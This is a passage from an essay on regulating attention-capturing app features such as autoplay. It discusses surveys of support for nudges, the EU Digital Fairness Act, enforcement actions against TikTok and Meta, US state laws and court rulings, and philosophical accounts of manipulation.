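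No campus-wide break took place. The company that supplied the students had, on average, only 7% of each university's undergraduates registered, so recruiting two-thirds of them was unlikely. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording may have come close to deception. In the Instagram survey, students estimated about a 45% chance of recruiting enough people, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the platform.

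Selection bias is a bigger worry, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a study that might ask them to leave the platform. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, lower than the headline figure but still close to half.

### What this implies for measures aimed at individuals

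Like the pupils in the earlier class of 25, the average TikTok user in the experiment would have been worse off quitting alone. How much tools aimed at individuals can help depends on why people stay. The researchers asked users who wanted a world without the platform why they still used it. On Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction or poor self-control. On TikTok the figures were 40% and 33%, so individual tools seem able to help more there.

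The fear of missing out may be weaker than the 76% suggests. When the researchers asked the same Instagram users how they would feel if they were the only one to leave the platform, only 38% mentioned this fear. About a third said they wouldn't mind, and roughly a sixth expected to benefit. A time limit or a rearranged phone might be enough for these students.

An agreement among friends might not hold either. In the class of 25, leaving became worthwhile for each pupil once ten others had left. But the students in the experiment still wanted $39 to leave TikTok after their peers had received offers to leave, so many of them would have been tempted to stay while the others left. This is only a partial test, because the students knew that some peers would refuse and that the rest of the world would still be online.

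All these figures concern quitting altogether. A student who turns off autoplay can still see her friends' plans and jokes, so the $55 loss is weak evidence of what she would lose by using the app for half an hour less. In their 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest changing the default number and type of notifications for all users, which would lower the pressure on everyone at once. They also want regulators to examine features that increase what non-users miss, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people without an account. Some of the four economists have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have an interest in one of the remedies they describe.

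### Approval of nudges in general

Governments can also ask people what they think of a proposed nudge. The largest set of such surveys comes from Sunstein and the economist Lucia Reisch. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. Respondents approved or disapproved of 15 hypothetical policies, including calorie labels, supermarket checkouts without sweets and automatic enrolment in green energy. The questions never used the word "nudge", and none concerned online design.

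Majorities generally approved of nudges, except in Japan. Sunstein and colleagues combine these results with earlier surveys from the United States and Europe and sort countries into three groups. Most, including Russia, back nudges that seem to serve people's interests and have a legitimate purpose. China and South Korea approve of nearly all nudges. Japan, Denmark and Hungary are noticeably less supportive. The researchers suspect that trust in government partly explains these differences. In later surveys across five countries, people who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges.

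Some of the approval may come from the wording. Several items began with a worthy aim, such as "To reduce childhood obesity", and respondents could not say how strongly they felt. But majorities in six European countries rejected two defaults that served good causes, a donation to the Red Cross and a carbon charge on air tickets, even though anyone could opt out. Four of the six nevertheless backed a compulsory meat-free day in public canteens, which removes an option. People seem to care about what a measure takes from them as well as whether they can opt out. Turning autoplay off by default takes no money from users, so it might be popular, but that is a guess based on surveys about food and energy.

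None of these surveys offered people a boost in the strict sense of skill training. The closest comparison is between defaults and information. In a 2016 study by Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers, Americans rated most informative nudges as more acceptable than automatic ones. They also thought the informative nudges worked better, so their approval may have reflected the results they expected more than a dislike of being steered.

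### Resisting help towards a goal one shares

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, told students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States how effective each policy measure would be. In one experiment, students compared a rule that restaurants list healthy dishes first with a phone app that gives nutritional information. Between 21% and 37%, depending on the country, chose the app even when it would improve fewer people's diets, and almost half of these students would have accepted a loss of at least 12 percentage points in effectiveness. Most of the other participants chose whichever measure worked better.

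Resistance was stronger when the influence was hidden. In another scenario, the government required workplace cafeterias to play music that steers people away from unhealthy food without their awareness. Hardly anyone objected to the goal, but 31% to 45% disliked the method, and majorities in all three countries preferred green labels even if the labels worked less well. Opponents worried most about manipulation and where such policies might lead. About half of those who did not oppose the music also worried about manipulation.

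Arad and Rubinstein asked some students whether they would join a plan that put 8% of their salary into savings each month unless they cancelled it. They told others to imagine that the government had already enrolled them in this plan, and asked whether they would opt out. In Germany, 74% would have joined on their own, but only 42% to 55% would have stayed in after the government enrolled them. The gap was 13 to 18 percentage points in the United States and about 10 in Israel. Some students apparently rejected a plan they would otherwise have joined because the government had chosen it for them.

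Real defaults would probably work better than the one in this experiment. The students had to make a decision on the screen, so the experiment captured their irritation at the default but not the inertia that often leads employees to leave a default unchanged. Even so, some viewers who would gladly have turned autoplay off themselves might turn it back on if a law had turned it off for them. A company could encourage this by telling them that the government had changed their settings.

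### The 58% in the EU consultation

The European Union has asked about attention-capturing features directly. Of the respondents who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted these features to be opt-in, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) points out in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. This result has become an argument against the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which relies largely on letting users switch such features off. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stricter rules.

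The figure is correct but easy to over-read. It comes from the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), an online questionnaire that anyone could answer between July and October 2025. Of 1,733 respondents in the main analysis, 1,509 wanted some action and went on to a list of measures:

| Measure | Support among the 1,509 |
|---|---|
| Features off by default for minors | 78% |
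| Features off by default for everyone, with the option to turn them on | 58% |
| More control for consumers over the features | 53% |
| A ban on certain features for minors | 31% |

Respondents could tick as many measures as they liked, so the 58% did not have to choose an opt-in rule over an off switch. That 58% was 877 people, or 51% of all 1,733 respondents. Support for a ban was low even in a group so favourable to regulation, which suggests that many wanted protection that users could still override.

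People who answer a consultation have heard about it and care enough to spend time on it. Suppose 30% of Europeans want these features off by default and are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. They would make up 56% of respondents (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). The share among the public could be lower or higher than 58%, and we can't tell which from the consultation.

The respondents were unusual in other ways. Among consumers, 38% lived in the Netherlands, which has about 4% of the EU's population. Several asked in the comment boxes for continued access to video games they had bought, which suggests that gamers had told each other about the questionnaire. At most 20 of the 1,285 consumers who answered the question about age were minors, although the most popular measure was meant for minors.

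The European Commission also received 1,594 replies that appeared to belong to a single campaign, all of which supported having features off by default. It analysed these separately. Including them would have raised support for that measure among all respondents from 51% to 74%. The Commission warns that the responses are not a representative sample of the EU population.

### Majority approval and each person's consent

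Lawmakers could use a good random survey to learn whether most people share the aim of a measure, which methods they find underhand and whether a backlash is likely. The survey could not show whether the measure works, or whether it would leave a given user better off by her own judgement, which is the test defenders of nudging usually propose.

Approving of a rule for everybody is also different from consenting to it, which a person does for herself. An adult who wants autoplay off for teenagers has not consented for them. When 60% of TikTok users favour a campus-wide break, the other 40% have not agreed to it. Bursztyn and colleagues planned to pay students who preferred to stay on the app enough to make them willing to leave, whereas a law that closed the app for a month would not compensate them.

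An off-by-default rule burdens people who disagree with it much less, since they can turn the feature back on. But lawmakers could not assume that everyone who left it off had consented, because most participants in the Netflix trial had left autoplay on despite misgivings about it.

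## Laws and court cases: off switches, defaults and bans

A law about autoplay can leave nearly all the work to viewers or nearly none. A government can have schools teach people about the feature, make apps display a warning, make them include an off switch, make them leave autoplay off until viewers turn it on, or ban it.

| Measure | What the user still has to do | Example | Status in December 2026 |
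|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Learn a skill and apply it | Florida's school lessons on the effects of social media | In force since 2023 |
| Warning label | Read it and decide to stop | California's warning for minors | Enacted in 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |
| Off switch | Find the switch and use it | Article 17 of the EU's Digital Fairness Act | Proposed |
| Off by default | Nothing, unless they want the feature | Paid in-game currencies for minors, under the same Act | Proposed |
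| Ban | Nothing | Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | In force since December 2025 |

Some laws fall between two rows. If only a parent can turn a feature on, it is off by default for the parent but in effect banned for a teenager whose parent refuses. One bill can also cover most of the rows. The Digital Fairness Act would require sellers to disclose the odds for loot boxes (packs of game items that players buy without knowing what is inside), let adults turn them off, and ban them for under-18s, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

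Florida's public schools must teach pupils in grades 6 to 12 how social media affects them, including through addiction. The requirement places no duties on companies. The lessons are not quite a boost, because pupils can learn that an app is hard to put down without learning how to stop using it.

### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would be a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, replacing a 2005 directive that each had written into its own law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this change a legal precondition for enforcing consumer law centrally in some cases. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would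 apply twelve months after the law enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. In *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese press report on the draft, 张 (2026) adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and explains that the AI provision concerns systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking. On that description, users could turn off alerts about a stranger's post and still get alerts when a friend replies.

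An off switch is easier to define for autoplay than for a companion app's simulated relationship, because users come to the app for that relationship and it is unclear what would remain without it. A narrower switch could stop the app from starting conversations or from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye.

Companies would have to let adults disable these features. Stanciuc reports that the duty covers features designed to encourage compulsive use and features that companies could reasonably foresee would encourage it. This is broader than the Joint Research Centre's definition, which depends on the designer's aim. A company that has run an A/B test on autoplay would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee the result.

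The proposal also makes clear that European consumer law can apply to free services. That law protects people's "transactional decisions", a term that suggests purchases. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) clarifies that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. A design that distorts someone's decision to keep watching a free video app could therefore be unfair even though they never pay.

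A company could easily sabotage an off switch by hiding it deep in menus, resetting it with each update or asking every evening whether the user wants autoplay back. Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital fairness rules. A separate list of ten banned deceptive designs covers repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Together, the two rules would probably stop the cruder of these tactics.

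They would be less useful against a company that keeps the switch working but wins back the lost viewing in other ways, such as more tempting thumbnails. The Commission could respond with delegated acts, which let it update parts of a law without a new vote on the whole, but it would always be acting after companies had changed their designs.

Any breach of the digital fairness rules would automatically count as unfair. A regulator would have to show that an off switch was missing, but not that anyone watched longer as a result. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but a successful case would provide no evidence on whether off switches reduce use.

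The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole package, which also covers subscriptions, influencers and pricing, would bring consumers benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, against continuing costs to business of €678 million. To estimate the time that off switches save, an economist has to assume how many people will use them and how much less those people will then watch. The best evidence on the reduction in viewing is the small Netflix trial, and the share of people who would use a legally required switch is unknown.

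### Why the Commission rejected a default for everyone

In early 2025 the Commission was still considering a rule that would turn such features off by default. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the head of the Commission's consumer law unit, Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, told a conference that turning them off was "a real possibility". The Centre also describes heavy lobbying by technology companies against the Act. The final proposal turns features off by default only in some cases, such as paid game currencies for minors.

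Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the impact assessment rejected the default for all users partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Turning autoplay off by default can hurt advertising revenue only if people then watch less, so the Commission seems to expect that a default would reduce use substantially more than an off switch would. Lost revenue may still be a legitimate cost to weigh against the benefits, since advertising pays for services that people value, but it is no reason to doubt that the default would reduce use.

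The objection about consumers' experience is better. About half the people who turned autoplay off in the Netflix trial planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. But some people have to change the setting under either rule. If autoplay is off by default, these are the people who want it, rather than the people who want to stop. They are better placed to act, because they notice its absence as soon as the first video ends, while people who would be better off without autoplay may never think about the setting.

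The Commission could also have required companies to ask viewers on first use whether they want autoplay, similar to Apple's prompt about tracking. This would leave the decision with viewers without relying on them to search a menu, and it would be harder to describe as the government choosing for them. But people may press whichever button gets them to the video, as they do with cookie banners.

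### Minors and the KIDS Act

European rules for minors rely more on defaults. Under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, platforms that minors can use must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to comply, which recommend turning off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default on minors' accounts. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the guidelines describe measures platforms *may* take, so a company can try to show that it protects minors in some other way.

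In September 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules in a separate regulation, the KIDS Act. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) describes plans to keep children under 13 off social media and to make companies provide platforms that are safe for minors. Neither the KIDS Act nor the Digital Fairness Act is law yet, but they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in the articles that create duties, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

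In November 2025 the European Parliament called for stronger measures for minors than the Commission has proposed for adults: a ban on the most harmful addictive practices, and other addictive features turned off by default on minors' accounts. The Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* gives the vote as 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions. The resolution is not binding, but Parliament will have to agree to the final text of both Acts, so the proposed off switch for adults may still change.

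Other governments have gone straight to age limits. Australia requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but 张 reports that the Constitutional Council blocked it over concerns about free expression, privacy and age checks. The United Kingdom plans a ban for under-16s, but Parliament has not yet approved it.

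As the French case illustrates, any measure that applies only to minors requires platforms to find out who is a minor, which they can hardly do without checking adults' ages too. A default for everyone would need no age checks, which is an advantage regardless of how many minutes it saves.

### The findings against TikTok and Meta

The EU cases that have gone furthest fall under the Digital Services Act, which is already in force. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations break the Act. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night.

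The Commission also found that the screen-time tools TikTok offered in its defence were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and that the parental controls it offered demanded time and skill from parents. TikTok's own test is consistent with the finding on screen-time tools, as its 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' use by a minute and a half a day. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change its basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

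In July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reports that Meta must disable both features or face a fine of up to $12 billion, 6% of its annual revenue of about $200 billion. The word "breach" in that title is premature, because preliminary findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can answer it. Only a final decision, which the company can appeal in court, establishes an infringement.

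Even a final decision would establish less than many campaigners hope. The Act requires TikTok to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission can win by showing that TikTok's assessment was careless and its tools were weak. It doesn't have to measure how much better teenagers would sleep without infinite scroll, and nobody has done so in a large trial.

Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that existing EU law already addresses the harms the Act targets (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). The Irish law firm William Fry does list three laws that may apply to addictive design, covering unfair commercial practices, digital services and data protection, though none regulates it directly. But TikTok made this argument while contesting the main attempt to use existing law.

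Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Digital Services Act is too narrow and its enforcement too weak to prevent harmful design. The Act's rules for online platforms apply to services that spread their users' content, so they don't cover Netflix's autoplay. The Digital Fairness Act would apply to any business that deals with consumers. Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission took about two years to reach preliminary findings in its TikTok investigation, and TikTok's feed was still the same at that point.

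### American state laws and free speech

In the United States, states have passed most of the laws, and companies have challenged many of them on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Congress has not settled the matter. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills in August 2026 that conflict with a House package that several senators called "toothless".

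California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids companies to give minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The term roughly means a feed that uses information about the user to select posts. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The law also restricts notifications at night and during school hours, and requires companies to hide the number of likes by default. New York passed a similar law on feeds and night-time notifications the same year. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finishes the detailed rules.

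NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued over the California law. A federal judge blocked the limits on notifications at the end of 2024. In September 2025 an appeals court blocked the rule on likes because it thought the rule probably regulated speech based on its content. It declined to block the restriction on feeds. The court reasoned that whether a feed is speech depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade association could not argue the point for all its members. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately.

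Those cases depend on a question the Supreme Court left open in 2024. The Court said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, much as a newspaper editor does, but it expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that defends its feed as editorial judgement may have to argue that the feed does more than predict what will keep people watching, and its internal documents could make that argument harder.

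Utah went further and required companies to disable autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications on minors' accounts. A federal judge blocked the law in September 2024 because it singled out social media companies based on the content they carry. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, which only a parent can change. NetChoice challenged that law too. Virginia's limit, as written, resembles TikTok's 60-minute prompt, but teenagers can get past TikTok's prompt by typing the passcode 1234.

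Warning labels don't change the product, but courts treat them as compelled speech. A state can generally require a company to print uncontroversial facts. Colorado required platforms to warn minors about the effects of social media after an hour of use or late at night, but a federal judge blocked the requirement in November 2025. Companies can challenge such warnings as controversial by citing the scientific dispute over whether social media harms the average teenager.

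California's later warning law, AB 56, tries to avoid this by attributing its message to the US Surgeon General. It requires a label for at least ten seconds when a minor first opens the app each day, and another for thirty seconds after three hours of use and every hour after that. The minor can dismiss the first label but not the later ones, so the later ones add friction as well as inform. If they reduce use, the delay may contribute more than the words, as it did in the experiment with one sec. Minnesota and New York have also passed warning-label laws.

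None of these rulings is about whether a measure works. A judge can block an effective law because it restricts too much speech, or let an ineffective one stand because the wrong party sued. When courts examine evidence at this early stage, they mostly ask whether the state has shown a real problem and whether it could have addressed that problem with less effect on speech.

### The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement

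In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, and awarded her $6 million. She said Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child. 张 reports testimony that she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager and developed body dysmorphia and severe depression. Her lawyers produced a 2015 document in which Meta staff discussed exploiting teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them as users.

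Her lawyers focused on the design of the apps because Section 230, a federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A plaintiff who sues over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll can argue that the company's own product caused the injury.

The jury heard one person's history and concluded that the companies' conduct was a substantial cause of her injuries. The verdict does not bind juries in other cases, and it does not show which feature harmed her or whether she would have been well if autoplay had been off. Her use was also so extreme that her case provides little evidence about a teenager who spends two hours a day on the same apps. The verdict may still put more pressure on companies than any of the statutes. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, expects that a run of similar verdicts would force companies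 to rethink their designs.

In September 2026 Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement of claims by 52 state and territorial attorneys general that it had knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram. Davy (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, reports the lawyer Kandi Parsons's view that the deal's safety requirements resemble laws that roughly half the states already have. A settlement can secure design changes that a statute may not, because a company that has agreed to a change is poorly placed to argue that it violates its freedom of speech. But this settlement binds only Meta, and teenagers can move to other companies' apps that lack these protections.

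### Leaving the work to users

Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Digital Fairness Act makes people protect themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. The burden grows with each service, so someone who uses twelve apps, each with four features covered by Article 17, would have 48 settings to find. She predicts that the controls will confuse and tire users, as cookie banners did, and that calls to weaken the law in the name of simplification will follow. If she is right, the failure of a weak measure could also become an argument against the next proposal.

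She also thinks the proposal misunderstands who is vulnerable. Article 5(3) would extend special protection to people in a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair" their judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because it recognises that vulnerability can come from someone's situation as well as from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal replies, in effect, that the threshold is still too high, because exhaustion and loneliness also change how people respond to commercial pressure. An ordinary late night would probably not qualify as a grave circumstance, even though that is when many people most wish they had stopped.

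An off switch is still useful for people who know they will keep watching, because they can set it before they start. Its value depends on details that lawmakers could specify, such as whether the setting stays in place after an update and whether turning autoplay back on takes effect immediately or only the next day. In the trial by Allcott and his co-authors, changes to the limits took effect the next day.

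Lawmakers could also cut the number of switches. California has passed a law requiring web browsers to offer, from 2027, a single setting that sends every website a signal not to sell the user's data. A phone could send all its apps a similar signal about autoplay and streaks. That would reduce the 48 settings to one, though the user would still have to know it exists.

### Do individual measures displace systemic ones?

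In 2022 the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both promoted nudges, argued that their field had been wrong to focus on the "i-frame", which looks for ways to help individuals behave better within existing rules, rather than the "s-frame", which looks at the rules themselves. They said that the i-frame's effects are usually small, that it draws attention away from taxes and regulation, and that companies that oppose regulation promote it for that reason. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

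TikTok judged its 60-minute screen-time prompt partly by whether press coverage made people trust the company more. A parent who hears that TikTok has a daily limit for teenagers may see less need for a law.

Experiments show that this can happen with other topics. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein reported six experiments in which people considered a carbon tax, with or without the alternative of enrolling households in green energy by default. Support for the tax fell when the default was available, including among people involved in making policy. The researchers attributed this to false hope, because the default seemed to offer a painless solution. When they told people how little the default would achieve, support for the tax no longer fell, and people still liked the default.

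In a later paper, Hagmann, Chater, Loewenstein and Yi-tsen Liao studied climate change, retirement saving and public health with 1,800 participants. People who had read about policies aimed at individuals were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem than those who had read about taxes and mandates. They were also more likely to give money to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

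Other researchers find much less displacement. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Alexander Maki found that encouraging one environmentally friendly behaviour had almost no effect, on average, on support for environmental policy. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that a focus on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. The findings may differ partly because offering people a painless alternative to a tax invites them to drop the tax, whereas asking them to save energy at home does not suggest that the tax is unnecessary.

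All these experiments measure opinions soon after people read something, and they concern matters where the systemic measure costs the public money. A rule that turns autoplay off would mean an extra click for most users, so they would have less reason to seize on an easier option. The evidence from the politics of screen time so far is also mixed. The Commission dropped a default in favour of an off switch, as Chater and Loewenstein would predict. But it also cited the weakness of TikTok's tools as a reason for demanding changes to the design.

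American courts offer a clearer way for an off switch to displace a stronger rule. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that a less restrictive measure wouldn't work. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable companies fully scramble sexual channels or show them only late at night. Households could already have a channel blocked for free, and the court thought the government should have tried publicising that option, even though fewer than one in 200 had used it. A company could make the same argument against a law requiring autoplay to be off by default, and an off switch that hardly anyone uses might help it win. The argument may be weaker where a law affects only minors, because in 2025 the court applied a less demanding test to age checks on pornography sites.

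In a commentary published with Chater and Loewenstein's article, Hertwig accepts much of their case against nudging but defends boosts as a first response while industry opposition slows systemic reform. The slow pace of the TikTok case supports his argument. Other commentators, including Lina Koppel and Jay Van Bavel, suggest that individual steps can lead to systemic change if they become part of how people see themselves. For example, British parents who agreed among themselves to delay giving their children smartphones went on to campaign for legislation.

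Both kinds of measure may plausibly be needed, but that claim assumes that boosts help in the meantime, and for overuse the only evidence of this is one small trial. The argument also separates the two frames too sharply. A mandatory off switch regulates companies but leaves the result to individuals, while a mandatory default works as a nudge and reaches everyone. The carbon experiments suggest a simple precaution against displacement, which is to make companies publish the measured effect of each tool, because a parent who knows how little TikTok's daily limit reduces time on the app is unlikely to mistake it for a solution.

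### When governments limited time directly

Systemic measures can fail too. From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and six in the morning. A study published in 2018 found that the rule cut affected teenagers' internet use by a few minutes a day in its first full year, but the reduction did not last and the teenagers did not sleep meaningfully more. South Korea abolished the rule after a decade.

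China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days from 2019. David Zendle and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no fall in heavy gaming. Their data did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. Minors may also have played on their parents' accounts, or some companies may not have enforced the limit. China tightened the rules in 2021, after the period the researchers studied.

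Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of Australia's age limit, according to the government. This figure measures compliance but not the effect on children, who can each have several accounts and can watch many videos without one. To learn whether the limit helps, researchers need to know how under-16s now spend their time and how they sleep, compared with similar teenagers elsewhere.

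Both Asian curfews tried to stop people who wanted to play, so players had good reason to look for ways around them. People have less reason to evade a default that turns autoplay off, because they can turn it back on. The default may therefore work better than a curfew for people who watch out of inertia, but do nothing for those determined to watch. The EU could test this before the Digital Fairness Act takes effect by having a few large services turn autoplay off for a random tenth of their adult users and report how late-night viewing changes.

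## The argument over consent: do nudges and boosts also steer people?

A law that turned autoplay off would change how millions of adults spend their evenings without asking any of them first. The companies that turned it on didn't ask either. Critics of nudging can build an argument on this similarity:

1. Attention-capturing design is wrong because it influences people in ways they have not agreed to.
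2. Nudges also influence people in ways they have not agreed to.
3. So nudges are wrong for the same reason.

The first premise is too broad. Few people object to the influence of a shop window, a friend's enthusiasm or a teacher's smile, though nobody agrees to it in advance. Critics therefore usually make the narrower objection that the influence is manipulative. The argument then succeeds only if nudges and attention-capturing design both manipulate people.

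Even if nudges manipulate people, some may be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which hardly seems wrong on balance. Many philosophers would call manipulation "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. On this view, a manipulative nudge could be worth using, but a measure that worked as well without manipulation would be better.

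### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about the definition, and their definitions give different verdicts on autoplay itself.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who published an early critique of nudging in 2010, emphasise intention. A canteen's layout affects what people eat even if nobody planned it, but they argue, in a passage Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They accept that an honest attempt to persuade may succeed because of the speaker's smile, but they still see a great difference between aiming to persuade people and aiming to shape their choices. By this standard, a company that turns autoplay on to keep people watching and a government that turns it off to help them stop are both imposing their will.

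Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They compare two groups of friends. One group parades fine martinis in front of a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. The other group knows that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He reads the articles and decides to stay sober. By their definition, only the second group manipulates him, because he doesn't know that anyone is trying to influence him, even though the influence does him good.

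They also considered a feature of Uber's app that lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers could see what was happening and may have felt pressured, but probably did not feel tricked, so the three did not consider the feature clearly manipulative. Autoplay works in much the same way. If they are right, the problem with autoplay is probably something other than manipulation, and the comparison with nudges has to start from that problem.

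Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the mistakes it causes. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he argues that drawing attention to a fact is manipulative if it makes the fact more prominent than its importance to the decision warrants. His more recent "Mistake Account" also covers pressure that leads people to act against their own better judgement. A woman who knows at midnight that she should stop watching but carries on makes this mistake. On this account, autoplay can manipulate her even though nothing about it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that it remains to be seen whether Noggle's explanation of pressure will convince others.

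The political theorist Martin Wilkinson argues that a nudge is manipulative if the nudger intends to control what people do and uses an underhand method. In his view, manipulating people wrongs them unless they consent, but a large benefit may justify a small amount of manipulation even without consent. His example is a pattern of lines painted on a road that makes drivers feel they are going faster than they are, so that they slow down.

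### Three measures compared

The table applies these ideas to autoplay and to three measures against overuse. The delay appears twice because consent depends on who installed it.

| Design | Can users easily notice it? | Does it work through a mistake? | Has each user agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay on by default | Yes | Often, late at night | No |
| Autoplay off by default | Yes, when the first video ends | Only for people who want it on but never change the setting | No |
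| A delay the user installed | Yes | No | Yes |
| A delay the law requires | Yes | No, though it makes opening the app more trouble | No |
| An unannounced change in ranking | No | It depends on what moves up | No |

Whether turning autoplay off by default manipulates people depends partly on why they leave it off. In his interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Hertwig said that defaults need "an inert citizen", but that people may also read a default as a recommendation. Someone who thinks "they must have turned this off for a reason" and agrees has taken advice. Wilkinson sees a similar difference in responses to a water bill that shows the average household's use. Some people may cut back just to fit in, but when he saw that his family used more than average, he looked for a leak and fixed it.

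The designers' intentions also matter. Wilkinson does not consider an opt-out pension manipulative if its designers recognise that some people have good reasons to leave, and want those people to do so. Lawmakers could take the same attitude to autoplay, but they would be harder to believe if they had also promised to ban it unless viewing fell.

A delay is the most visible of the three measures, but it may also be the most annoying. Some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, and nagging is one of their standard examples. Making someone pause every evening to confirm that she really wants to open an app comes close to nagging if the pause is compulsory, but if she installed it herself, she chose to be reminded.

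The definitions conflict most over the ranking change. Suppose a video service quietly ranks gripping videos lower after eleven at night so that people go to bed. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have to call this manipulation, because it resembles what the friends did when they posted the articles about calories. Noggle might not, because if the old ranking had made cliffhangers more prominent than their value to viewers justified, moving them down would correct a distortion.

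Both positions have some merit, but users cannot tell whether a company has corrected a distortion or introduced one. That is a reason to require companies to announce such changes, even if Noggle's definition is better.

### Some design has to be chosen

Hansen and Jespersen (2013) report in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that Thaler and Sunstein consider opposition to nudging a "literal non-starter", because the setting always influences people's decisions. For example, someone has to decide whether the next video starts automatically when one ends.

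People cannot avoid all accidental influence, but that alone does not justify influencing them on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of two rivals for a job travelling to their interviews on a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle one candidate to bump the other out of the door just before it closes.

The story fits a canteen whose manager had never thought about the layout. It fits autoplay less well, because companies chose the existing default deliberately and may have tested it on millions of people. In the subway version, someone is already pushing the candidate towards the door, and the question is whether a third passenger may push back. The existing push makes a protective default easier to defend, though it doesn't prove that the government should impose one. The government could also require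 the company to ask users for their consent.

The argument that some design is unavoidable also excuses the wrong measures. It applies to a ranking change that nobody hears about, since a feed must have some order, but not to a delay that everybody can see, since an app can open without one. Taken alone, the argument therefore favors the secret measure over the open one.

### Better off by whose judgement?

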